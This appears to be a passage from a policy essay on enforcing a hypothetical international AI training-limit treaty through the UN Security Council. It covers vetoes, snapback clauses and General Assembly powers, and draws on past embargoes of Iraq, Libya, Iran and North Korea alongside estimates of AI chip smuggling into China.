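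**Russia** doubts that the Council should deal with the subject. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states dominate the Council and might use it to lock in their lead in AI. According to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, he wants specialised forums to handle cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and each state to decide for itself how humans control its AI. He also wants international talks to proceed by consensus, which would give every government something like a veto.

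Repkin cited the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which had just agreed a report with a working definition and measures for human control, as a forum that works. But the Washington Post reported that Russia and the United States effectively blocked a binding agreement and had several provisions on human control removed, according to Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026). Not all Russian officials dismiss the danger, though. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's own security council, said that fears of AI escaping control were not groundless and that states would do well to agree common principles, according to Москва 24's *Медведев* (2026).

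These positions would make an AI resolution hard to write even before anyone was accused. The United States already restricts chip sales to its rivals and might well support an embargo on a hostile state, but it opposes a general rule that would cover American companies. China could perhaps accept a general rule made at the UN, but it objects to barriers such as a chip embargo. A resolution containing both a rule and an embargo, as enforcing a treaty would require, would give each country a reason to vote against it.

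A narrower text would have a better chance of avoiding a veto. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and notify others of serious incidents. Such a ban would fit China's wish to stop terrorists misusing AI, but it would add little to what resolution 1540 already forbids and would not limit anybody's training runs.

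### A hotline, an appeal and a resolution on hospitals

Three days after the briefing, China and the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents. Their leaders had agreed on it at a summit in Washington, along with a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due in November. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that the two governments did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

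The channel between Washington and Beijing could still matter for the Council, which usually acts on a dangerous programme only after the main powers have agreed in private. In 2006 China and Russia accepted Iran's referral to the Council as part of such an agreement. If the United States and China agreed that a training run in a third country was dangerous, the other permanent members would find it harder to oppose Council action. But the two could also use the channel to keep an embarrassing incident away from the Council.

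Other governments want more than a hotline. Just before the General Assembly opened, the leaders of about twenty states, mostly European but including Canada, called for binding safety measures and a global oversight body, without American or Chinese support. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) likened the body to one that Anthropic had suggested. On 24 November Guterres told the Council that it had a special duty to stop competition over new technology from destabilising international peace. Xinhua reported that he asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible, independent oversight, and said that accountability must extend to the companies. In the same debate Fu warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*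 (2026).

In early December the Council adopted a resolution on protecting hospitals in war zones, with the United States and Russia abstaining. It was the first Council resolution on the humanitarian effects of emerging warfare technology, according to *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones* (Massoud, 2026). Its subject is narrow and far from limits on AI training. The abstentions suggest that even this subject made two permanent members uneasy, though not enough to veto the resolution.

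### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed to give up the veto on atomic control but keep it on all other subjects. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan on 14 June to the Atomic Energy Commission, which the UN had just set up to work out how to control the technology. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. A state that cheated would face swift punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the commission.

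The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first agree to ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He refused any change to the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while its rival was still armed. The Soviet Union was also secretly building a bomb. The Council then had eleven members, most of them friendly to the United States, and without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on punishment.

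The commission endorsed the main American proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

The veto clause made agreement harder, but it was probably not the main reason the plan failed, because the two governments disagreed about almost everything else too. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought Moscow would read the talk of punishment as a threat of war. His report had relied on warning time instead. If a state seized the international plants, the others would know at once and would have perhaps a year to respond before that state had a bomb. An AI treaty offers much less time, since the closed data centre could complete a forbidden run in only seven weeks.

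The order of steps would be just as contentious for AI. If the leading country proposed to keep its most powerful models until inspectors had checked every other country's data centres, its rivals would raise Gromyko's objection again. Removing the veto would also require amending the Charter, which two-thirds of UN members must ratify, including all five permanent members of the Council.

A promise not to use the veto would be easier, because it doesn't require amending the UN Charter. France and Mexico proposed one in 2015 for cases of mass atrocity, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined. Parties to an AI treaty could make a similar promise for cases where a state refuses inspections. A permanent member that broke this promise would violate the treaty, but its veto would probably still count.

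### How snapback worked

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided the veto by reversing what it did. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, lifted the earlier UN sanctions but let a participant in the deal bring them back. The steps were as follows:

1. A participant notified the Council that it believed another participant was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
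2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.
4. If the Council did not adopt it, all the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Iran's supporters on the Council could not use a veto to block the sanctions, because the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. But the right to restore them would expire with the original resolution on 18 October 2025.

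The first attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran through snapback failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and in August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was in breach. It argued that it could still trigger snapback because resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, successive Council presidents declined to put a resolution to the vote, and almost no government treated the sanctions as restored.

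France, Germany and Britain had never left the nuclear deal. In the summer of 2025 they offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not satisfy them, and they used the clause seven weeks before the deadline.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | France, Germany and Britain notify the Council | None needed |
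| 19 September | The Council votes on keeping the sanctions lifted | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | China and Russia propose six more months for diplomacy | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| 28 September, midnight GMT | The sanctions return | None needed |
| 18 October | Resolution 2231 would have expired | None needed |

Nobody needed to use a veto, because only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, five short of the nine votes required.

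China, Russia and Iran argued that the notification was void because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had skipped its required dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and had tried for years to use it. After 18 October the three countries declared that resolution 2231 had ended, and with it the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

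Governments have since divided along the same lines. The European Union reimposed its sanctions on 29 September 2025, and Japan and Turkey froze Iranian assets within days. China and Russia do not apply the restored measures. They have also stopped the monitoring from working, first by refusing a chair for the Iran committee and then with their September 2026 veto against the experts. Snapback restored the legal duties without a vote, but China and Russia could still block the people meant to monitor compliance.

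### What the General Assembly can do

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In the summer of 1950 the Council could support South Korea against invasion only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Once he returned, the United States and its allies turned to the Assembly, which adopted resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, on 3 November. Under it, if a veto prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine Council members can call an emergency session, and because that vote is procedural, no state can veto it.

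The General Assembly can act quickly. Russia vetoed a resolution on Ukraine on 25 February 2022, and two days later the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to five with 35 abstentions. The closed data centre would complete about a tenth of the forbidden run in those five days.

It can also recommend an embargo on technology. In May 1951, after China had entered the Korean War, the Assembly advised all states to stop sending China and North Korea arms, petroleum, "atomic energy materials" and goods useful for making weapons. The United States and its allies largely complied, while the Soviet Union and its allies kept supplying both countries. Britain dropped its stricter controls on trade with China in 1957.

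An Assembly resolution on AI would probably work much the same way. Governments that already wanted an embargo would have political cover, and those that did not could lawfully ignore it. The resolution would not override a treaty promise to supply chips, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives priority only to obligations, and the resolution would not create one. It would also need a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and many developing countries fear exclusion from AI more than the technology itself. In September 2026 Nigeria's vice president told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," as Hendrix reported.

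Since April 2022, a veto has also had a small political consequence. Resolution 76/262 requires the General Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, and the state that cast it can speak first. The September 2026 veto on the Iran experts falls under this rule. The Assembly cannot reverse a veto, but a government that used one to shield a secret AI programme would have to defend it publicly before all the other members.

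### Coalitions and countermeasures

States do not need the Council's permission to stop selling something. They have no general duty to trade unless they have promised to in a treaty, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary ban on intervention. Most of an AI embargo could therefore rest on national export controls. No UN body took part when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China in October 2022, or when the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own rules on chip-making tools the next year.

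Which states join such a coalition matters much more than their number. The few supplier states could cut off most new chips by themselves, but they could not bind traders in other countries. The twenty or so governments that asked for binding safety measures in September 2026 could do little about chips without the United States.

Some measures go beyond refusing to trade and would break a legal duty to the target. A state might freeze the reserves of the target's central bank, which normally enjoy immunity, or remotely disable chips the target has already paid for, despite a treaty protecting the target's investments. The state would then need a legal excuse, usually that it is taking a countermeasure. Under the conditions the International Law Commission set out in 2001, it must first ask the target to comply and must normally give notice. Its response must be proportionate to the injury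 and reversible as far as possible, must not involve force, and must end when the target complies.

An injured state may take countermeasures, but lawyers disagree about whether other states may. This matters when a treaty party trains a forbidden model but has not yet harmed anyone. The commission's rules let other states demand that the violator stop if it has broken a duty that protects a shared interest. The commission deliberately left open whether they can also take countermeasures. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, although Russia had invaded Ukraine and not them, and some lawyers treat this as evidence that the law now allows such countermeasures. China and Russia reject the idea. In 2019 Estonia's president argued that friendly states should be able to take countermeasures on behalf of a victim of a cyberattack, while the French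 defence ministry ruled this out the same year.

An AI treaty could largely avoid this dispute. Under the commission's rules, every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, and the commission gave disarmament treaties as an example. A limit on training runs is similar, because each state accepts it only on condition that its rivals do too. The drafters could say so in the text and list the measures that parties may take, such as suspending chip licences and cloud accounts, so that a violator would have consented to them in advance. The coalition could refuse to trade with a state that never joined, but without that consent it would have much weaker grounds for anything more.

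### One data centre, three owners

If a government trains a model above the treaty limit in the closed data centre and turns the inspectors away, the outcome depends heavily on which countries are its allies.

If the government is a **permanent member**, it will veto any order under Chapter VII. Other members could propose an investigation under Chapter VI and ask it to abstain, but it would probably refuse. The General Assembly could condemn the run within a week. After that, only a coalition could apply pressure. Against China, the United States and its partners could tighten existing controls, but China makes some chips at home, and the 60,000 chips in the building would keep running. A coalition against the United States could hardly form, because it would need the support of American chip designers and Taiwan. Europe could withhold some tools and materials, but retaliation would hurt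 it quickly. In either case, the realistic hope is a private bargain in which Washington and Beijing each accept limits because each fears the other's next model.

If the violator is an **ally** of a permanent member, that member can veto any measure against it. Russia vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on Syria between 2011 and 2020, and the United States has often done the same for Israel. But the permanent member may also be its ally's main supplier of chips and cloud services, in which case it could stop the programme more easily than the Council could, by withholding them. It might be willing to do so if a weaker ally's model could rival its own, but would be much less willing if its own companies had built the data centre and expected to use the results. American companies are already building very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

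If an **isolated state** owns the data centre, the Council can work as it was meant to under the Charter, and its members could follow the Iranian sequence of 2006. The main suppliers would have few reasons to resist, and nobody would lose a close partner. However, states seldom stay isolated. In 2006 no permanent member was willing to veto sanctions on Iran's behalf, but twenty years later two were. Russia voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea up to 2017, but ended the monitoring of them in 2024, when it was using North Korean shells in Ukraine. An isolated government would also struggle to buy 60,000 advanced chips, so the case the Council handles best is probably the least likely of the three.

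### A snapback clause for AI

Snapback looks like the most promising of these ways round the veto, because it worked in 2025 even though two permanent members opposed it. It would need several changes to be used for AI.

The biggest difficulty is that there are no old AI sanctions to restore. The Council had already adopted six resolutions on Iran's programme, and the clause revived them. For AI, the Council would have to write the embargo in advance, declare that a serious breach of the treaty would threaten the peace, and suspend the embargo until a breach occurred. All five permanent members would have to let that resolution pass knowing that it could one day apply to them, a risk they didn't face in 2015 because only Iran could be the target.

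The permanent members could exempt themselves. The treaty would then bind the countries with the most advanced AI less tightly than the rest, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the nuclear powers it recognises, and many governments would refuse to join on those terms. The clause would still help when the accused country is an ally of a permanent member. A permanent member might accept a general procedure before any ally of its own was accused. It could then withdraw its consent only through a new resolution, which any of the other four could veto.

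Who may start the procedure matters almost as much. In 2015 a single participant could do it, and copying that rule would let the United States or China impose an embargo on any of the other's partners with one letter. It would be safer to require a report from the inspectors that a government had refused them access, because the refusal is a public fact. China, Russia and Iran argued that another dispute procedure had to come first and that the accuser's own conduct was relevant, so the clause should explicitly rule out both arguments.

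A thirty-day deadline is too long, because the closed data centre would complete more than 60 per cent of its run in that time. A seven-day deadline would limit it to about 15 per cent but leave little time to correct an honest mistake, such as a visit refused because of a fire. The inspectors should therefore be able to cancel the procedure themselves once they get in.

The sanctions also need a way to end. If the Council had to renew them every six months, a permanent member protecting the target could veto the renewal. If only a new resolution could lift them, a permanent member hostile to the target could veto it and keep them in force indefinitely, even after the target had fully complied. The resolution could instead end the embargo automatically when the inspectors certify that they have had access for, say, 90 days. It should give the panel of experts a mandate that starts and ends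 with the sanctions, so that nobody can end the monitoring while the embargo continues.

A treaty could also reverse the default without involving the Council. The World Trade Organization has done this in trade disputes since 1995. A panel's ruling stands unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under a similar rule, a party that turned inspectors away would lose access to the other parties' chips, tools and cloud services after seven days unless a large majority voted otherwise. The rule would bind only the treaty's members, but it would cover most of the goods that matter if the main supplier states had joined. It could apply even to a permanent member of the Council, which would have one vote like every other party. That member could still leave the treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The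 treaty would therefore need to keep the suspension in force against a state that left after a breach.

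## What past embargoes achieved

Snapback and similar clauses can bring an embargo into force without a vote, but the embargo may still achieve little. Studies have found low success rates for sanctions. Results vary widely, however, and the few embargoes aimed at weapons programmes are more informative for AI than the averages.

### How often sanctions work

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, studied every targeted sanctions regime the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, the researchers divided the 23 regimes into 63 episodes because a regime's aims change over the years. They judged each episode on whether it coerced the target, constrained it or signalled disapproval. An episode counted as effective only if it ended roughly as the Council wanted and the sanctions contributed to that result.

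Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and when do sanctions work?* that sanctions meant to coerce worked 10 per cent of the time, while those meant to constrain or to signal worked 27 per cent of the time. This fits the case for using an AI embargo to restrict a government's access to chips rather than to press it to change its mind, although constraint also usually failed. Most of the episodes concerned civil wars and terrorism, so they are weak evidence about denying technology to a well-organised state.

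The much larger Global Sanctions Database covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023, including sanctions imposed by the UN, groups of states and single governments. It sorts finished cases into total success, partial success, negotiated settlement and failure, using public documents and official announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Economic Sanctions*). Those governments are in effect judging their own policies, and after ten years of sanctions they may call a modest concession a success.

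Estimates usually put the overall success rate at about 30 per cent (e.g. Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, 2022), but the figure depends on what one counts. Of the 455 cases that aimed to defend human rights, about 40 per cent ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure, while the other 40 per cent were still running. The success rate for these cases is therefore about 40 per cent if the ongoing ones are included and about two-thirds if they are not.

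All these figures may understate the value of sanctions, because the governments that end up under them tend to be the ones least likely to give in. Suppose 100 governments consider a forbidden training run and 70 drop the idea because they expect an embargo. The Council sanctions the other 30, and three of them back down. A database of sanctions would show a success rate of 10 per cent, although 73 governments had given up the training run.

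There is some evidence for this effect. Felbermayr and colleagues report that when researchers counted threats of sanctions as well as actual sanctions, targets changed their policies in over half the cases. Threats worked better when the demand was precise and the expected cost was high. But many of the threats in that data concerned trade disputes, in which governments lose relatively little by giving way. A government that believes an AI model will decide the balance of power would see more to lose.

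Timing matters too. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that about 40 per cent of successes in changing behaviour came in the first year, while at least 60 per cent of failures had lasted more than three years. Over time, targets find new suppliers or make things themselves. They also stockpile if they expect sanctions, and a state that has just turned inspectors away would certainly expect them.

### Iraq after 1990

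The embargo on Iraq was the harshest the Council has ever imposed. It stopped almost all trade, including the oil exports that paid for nearly all the country's imports. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart one had decayed steadily since. They also thought Saddam Hussein meant to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended.

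Iraq still evaded the embargo on a large scale. It sold oil illegally to Jordan, Turkey and Syria, which had little wish to stop a trade that benefited them. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found in 2005 that Iraq had earned about $11 billion from smuggling and another $1.8 billion from kickbacks and surcharges, which more than 2,000 companies had paid on contracts that the UN supervised. Iraq also bought about 380 rocket engines abroad for the missiles that inspectors began destroying in 2003.

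It is hard to tell how much the embargo on Iraq achieved, because the 1991 war wrecked many weapons sites and inspectors dismantled much of what was left. The best evidence for the embargo comes from the four years after the inspectors left in December 1998, when Iraq expanded its missile work but did not rebuild its nuclear programme, even without inspections. Fear of another American attack may have been part of the reason.

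Under the embargo, Iraqi incomes collapsed and many children were malnourished. A 1999 survey suggested that half a million more young children had died than expected from earlier trends, and this figure discredited the embargo more than anything else did. Dyson and Cetorelli showed in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey, and later surveys found no comparable rise in child deaths. The hardship was still real, and the regime could influence who suffered most. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that authoritarian governments, including Iraq's, have used sanctions to reward supporters and punish opponents.

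Governments have largely given up total embargoes since then. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, complete trade sanctions covered 3 per cent of all country pairs in the early 1990s and less than 0.1 per cent since 2003. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* found no case in which targeted UN measures had caused serious humanitarian harm. An embargo on AI chips would be far closer to these targeted measures than to the embargo on Iraq, as long as hospitals could get computing power from somewhere.

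### Libya to 2003

Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, more than four years after the Security Council suspended its embargo on the country. That timing doesn't fit very well with the view, often repeated, that sanctions succeeded there. The Council had imposed the embargo over the Lockerbie bombing. It covered flights, arms and, from late 1993, some equipment for the oil industry, but it did not cover oil sales or mention nuclear technology. The Council suspended it in April 1999, when Libya handed over the two suspects, and lifted it in September 2003.

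Libya bought much of its nuclear technology while under an arms embargo, and the sellers, money and shipments all passed through countries that were supposed to be enforcing it. From 1997 the Khan network sold Libya 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more. Libya later ordered 10,000 of a better model and received plans for a bomb.

Several other things could explain why Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme. The United States still had its own sanctions, which kept American oil companies and their technology out. American troops had just overthrown the government of Iraq. In October 2003 Western agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so he knew they had found out about the programme. After years of spending, he had only a few working centrifuges. The UN embargo probably helped by showing him the harm isolation did, but it did not keep centrifuge technology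 out of Libya.

The embargo did achieve its original aim, the handover of suspects. Biersteker and van Bergeijk count this among the narrow demands that targets are more likely to meet, and they credit the promise to suspend sanctions with the breakthrough. A demand to stop a particular training run and let inspectors in would be similarly narrow, unlike a demand to develop AI responsibly.

The harm to civilians was modest compared with that in Iraq. Libyans had to travel by road to Tunisia or by boat to Malta to catch an international flight, which was hard on the sick, but oil money kept coming in. A worse consequence came in March 2011, days after Western aircraft started bombing Gaddafi's forces, when North Korea's foreign ministry declared that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave it defenceless. Governments that consider giving up a powerful AI model will know what happened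 to Libya.

### Iran from 2006

When the Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, Iran had installed a few hundred centrifuges. By November 2013 it had about 19,000. The embargo did not stop enrichment, but it made it harder for Iran to build better centrifuges. Iran had trouble buying carbon fibre and high-strength steel, and almost all its machines were versions of a 1970s design obtained from the Khan network. It bought other parts through front companies, many of them in Dubai.

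Iran started to bargain seriously after the United States and the European Union went well beyond what the Council had ordered. In 2012 they cut off much of Iran's banking, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half, and its currency lost more than half its value. Iranians then elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to negotiate, and the United States dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium.

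The UN resolutions made this easier by giving European and Asian governments a legal reason to join in. Both the resolutions and the American rules exempted medicine, but Iranian hospitals still ran short of cancer drugs because foreign banks would not risk handling the payments. An AI embargo with a well-written medical exemption could harm patients in the same way if cloud companies decided that customers in the embargoed country were not worth the legal risk.

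The UN sanctions that returned in September 2025 have not restored inspections at Iran's bombed nuclear sites. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that, seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. This is not a clean test of sanctions, because China and Russia do not apply them and Iran has been bombed in two wars. It does show that an embargo reveals little about what a state already has.

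### North Korea from 2006

North Korea is the clearest failure. The Council first imposed sanctions on the country days after its first nuclear test in October 2006, and kept tightening them until 2017. In April 2026 the head of the IAEA said North Korea had made "very serious" advances and had "a few dozen" warheads, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). He thought it had probably built another enrichment plant. In March the country reportedly tested a better engine for missiles that can reach the American mainland.

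The sanctions hurt North Korea's economy. In 2017 the Council banned the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, capped its fuel imports and ordered states to send its workers home by the end of 2019. Recorded exports fell by nearly 90 per cent the next year. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear complex if most of those measures ended. President Trump wanted more, and the talks collapsed. The embargo usually gets too little credit for bringing Kim to make an offer, but he already had nuclear weapons by then.

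North Korea has since found other income. It sent between 35,600 and 101,280 workers to at least 17 countries and earned $450 million to $800 million from them in 2025, according to MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). Most are in China. Russia disguises some as students, and some make military drones there. The North Korean government keeps 80 to 90 per cent of the workers' wages.

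Theft brings in more. North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the American figures in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That would more than pay for all 60,000 chips in the closed data centre. A state whose hackers can steal $1.4 billion from an exchange in one attack might also be able to steal model weights, and would then need far fewer chips.

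The effect on ordinary North Koreans is hard to measure. Aid groups complained of waiting months for permission to bring in medical equipment, and many factory workers lost their jobs because of the export bans. In January 2020 the government closed its borders against COVID-19, which cut trade and aid more than the Council's sanctions had. China and Russia blame the sanctions for much of the suffering, while Western governments blame the North Korean leadership for spending money on missiles.

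The sanctions on North Korea failed partly because of other states. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and has never wanted sanctions strict enough to bring down its government. Since 2023 Russia has needed North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine. But North Korea's leadership also believes that its survival depends on nuclear weapons, and no loss of coal revenue seems likely to change its mind.

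### The end of the panel and its replacement

For 14 years the Council unanimously renewed the panel of experts on North Korea. In March 2024, 13 members voted to renew it again, but China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records both sides' reasons. Russia called the panel a weapon of the West that analysed newspaper headlines and poor photographs. It had wanted all the sanctions to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid getting caught, and the United States said the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations.

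Other members had already made concessions, such as keeping the panel's midterm report confidential, but the panel still closed on 30 April 2024.

Eleven governments, among them the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the work. It has published three reports:

- In May 2025 it described North Korea's military trade with Russia. It counted at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets and over 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*.
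- In October 2025 it covered hacking and remote IT work. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* gives its figure of at least $1.65 billion stolen between January and September that year.
- In September 2026 it published its findings on overseas workers, after warning 35 countries in advance and inviting them to respond.

These reports are detailed, and the team can use intelligence from its members, which the old panel often could not get. But the panel had experts from Russia and China, so its findings were harder to dismiss as one side's case. Security Council Report notes that some Council members doubt whether the team has the same authority, and suggests that it admit more countries and explain its methods. The team relies partly on press reports that it cannot always verify, and its highest estimate for the number of workers is almost three times its lowest.

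The reports have had some effect. In late October 2026 the eleven governments and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions on hackers and on the export of workers. North Korea called their policy a "strategic failure", according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But no member of the team can make China send workers home, and neither could the old panel.

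Evasion may have become easier without UN monitors. A rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) used satellite images to count large ships at five North Korean ports, and found 783 in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025. Visits by sanctioned ships to foreign ports rose from four to 25. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the count includes ships with legal cargo, 2019 was an unusually bad year for North Korean trade, and the UN monitors were still at work for most of the period. North Korea's new friendship with Russia could account for much of the rise by itself.

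### The controls on AI chips

The UN has never imposed an embargo on AI. The nearest thing to a test is the United States' restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022 with partial help from allies. They are meant to constrain China's capabilities, they cover the relevant goods, and China is a large and capable country that badly wants the chips.

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, and thought 140,000 the most likely figure. The range is wide because little was known about the smuggling, and they had to rely on press reports and other public evidence.

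Trade records give a second estimate. When one country exports goods to another, both should record about the same value. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If the $3.2 billion gap was all AI servers, at perhaps $40,000 per chip including its share of the server, it would amount to about 80,000 chips. Some of the gap could be ordinary servers or recording errors, but the method also misses chips that were smuggled by other routes or misdeclared to Chinese customs.

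In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace the supply routes of restricted chips. Kondi found universities acquiring restricted Nvidia chips, shipments passing through Southeast Asia, and a complicated ownership structure behind Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed rents its servers to Chinese firms such as Alibaba, and it is suspected, so far without proof, of smuggling some into China.

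Renting chips exploits a gap in the rules more than it breaks them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, closing both routes completely would roughly double the time Chinese developers needed for a given amount of computing, which would be a serious constraint but would not amount to a ban.

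The same estimates can be applied to the embargoed state from earlier, which had 100,000 chips and needed 290 days for a run of 10^27 operations. If it smuggled in chips at a steady rate, the run would take:

| Chips smuggled in per year | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|
| None | 290 days |
| 10,000 | about 280 days |
| 140,000 | about 207 days |
| 300,000 | about 170 days |

With 290,000 chips and no embargo, the run would take 100 days. Smuggling at the middle rate would therefore cut the delay by slightly less than half. Few states could match China's network of traders, so the first two rows are more realistic for most targets.

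### Changing rules and Chinese chips

American export controls on chips have kept changing, and some chips have got past them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to cap chip exports to most of the world, and in May the Trump administration scrapped it. In April 2025 officials stopped Nvidia selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within earlier limits. They reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. That December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. By December 2026 Congress was debating tighter rules again.

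China has used the time to build up its own industry. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts put the number several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained a large stock of unfinished chips from TSMC through an intermediary. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, though a shortage of fast memory could well have kept it below that. If Huawei met that target, and each chip did half the work of those in the example, the year's output could complete 10^27 operations in under 100 days.

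China wanted its own chips long before the export controls of 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy Chinese ones. Embargoes weaken with age as their targets adjust in this way. The controls also kept the best chip-making tools out of China, and Huawei's factories would surely be producing more and better chips if they had those tools.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months. That gap alone can't show how much four years of controls have achieved, because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, find more efficient methods, and learn from American models by distillation. The controls may have achieved very little, or China might have caught up or moved ahead without them. The comparison also covers only models that companies have released. A shortage of chips may show more in how many people a company can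 serve and how many experiments it can run than in its best test score.

A Council embargo would change some of this. Malaysia and Singapore would have a legal duty to stop the shipments, whereas now they act mostly to stay on good terms with Washington. In 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, and Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained such chips. A panel of experts could request both sets of trade records and publish the mismatch between them. The United States could not on its own license sales to the target in exchange for a share of the revenue.

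China would veto an embargo against itself, so any UN embargo would target a weaker country, which Huawei could supply with chips. The Council would need Beijing to police exports of Chinese chips more strictly than it has policed imports of North Korean coal.

### Which lessons carry over

Chips are in some ways much better suited to an embargo than coal or oil. Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips, so a buyer cannot switch suppliers as easily as an oil exporter can switch customers. Iraq's neighbours could all buy its oil, and Russia easily found new customers after 2022. Felbermayr and colleagues note that China and India took 26 per cent of Russia's crude exports in 2021 and close to 75 per cent in early 2023.

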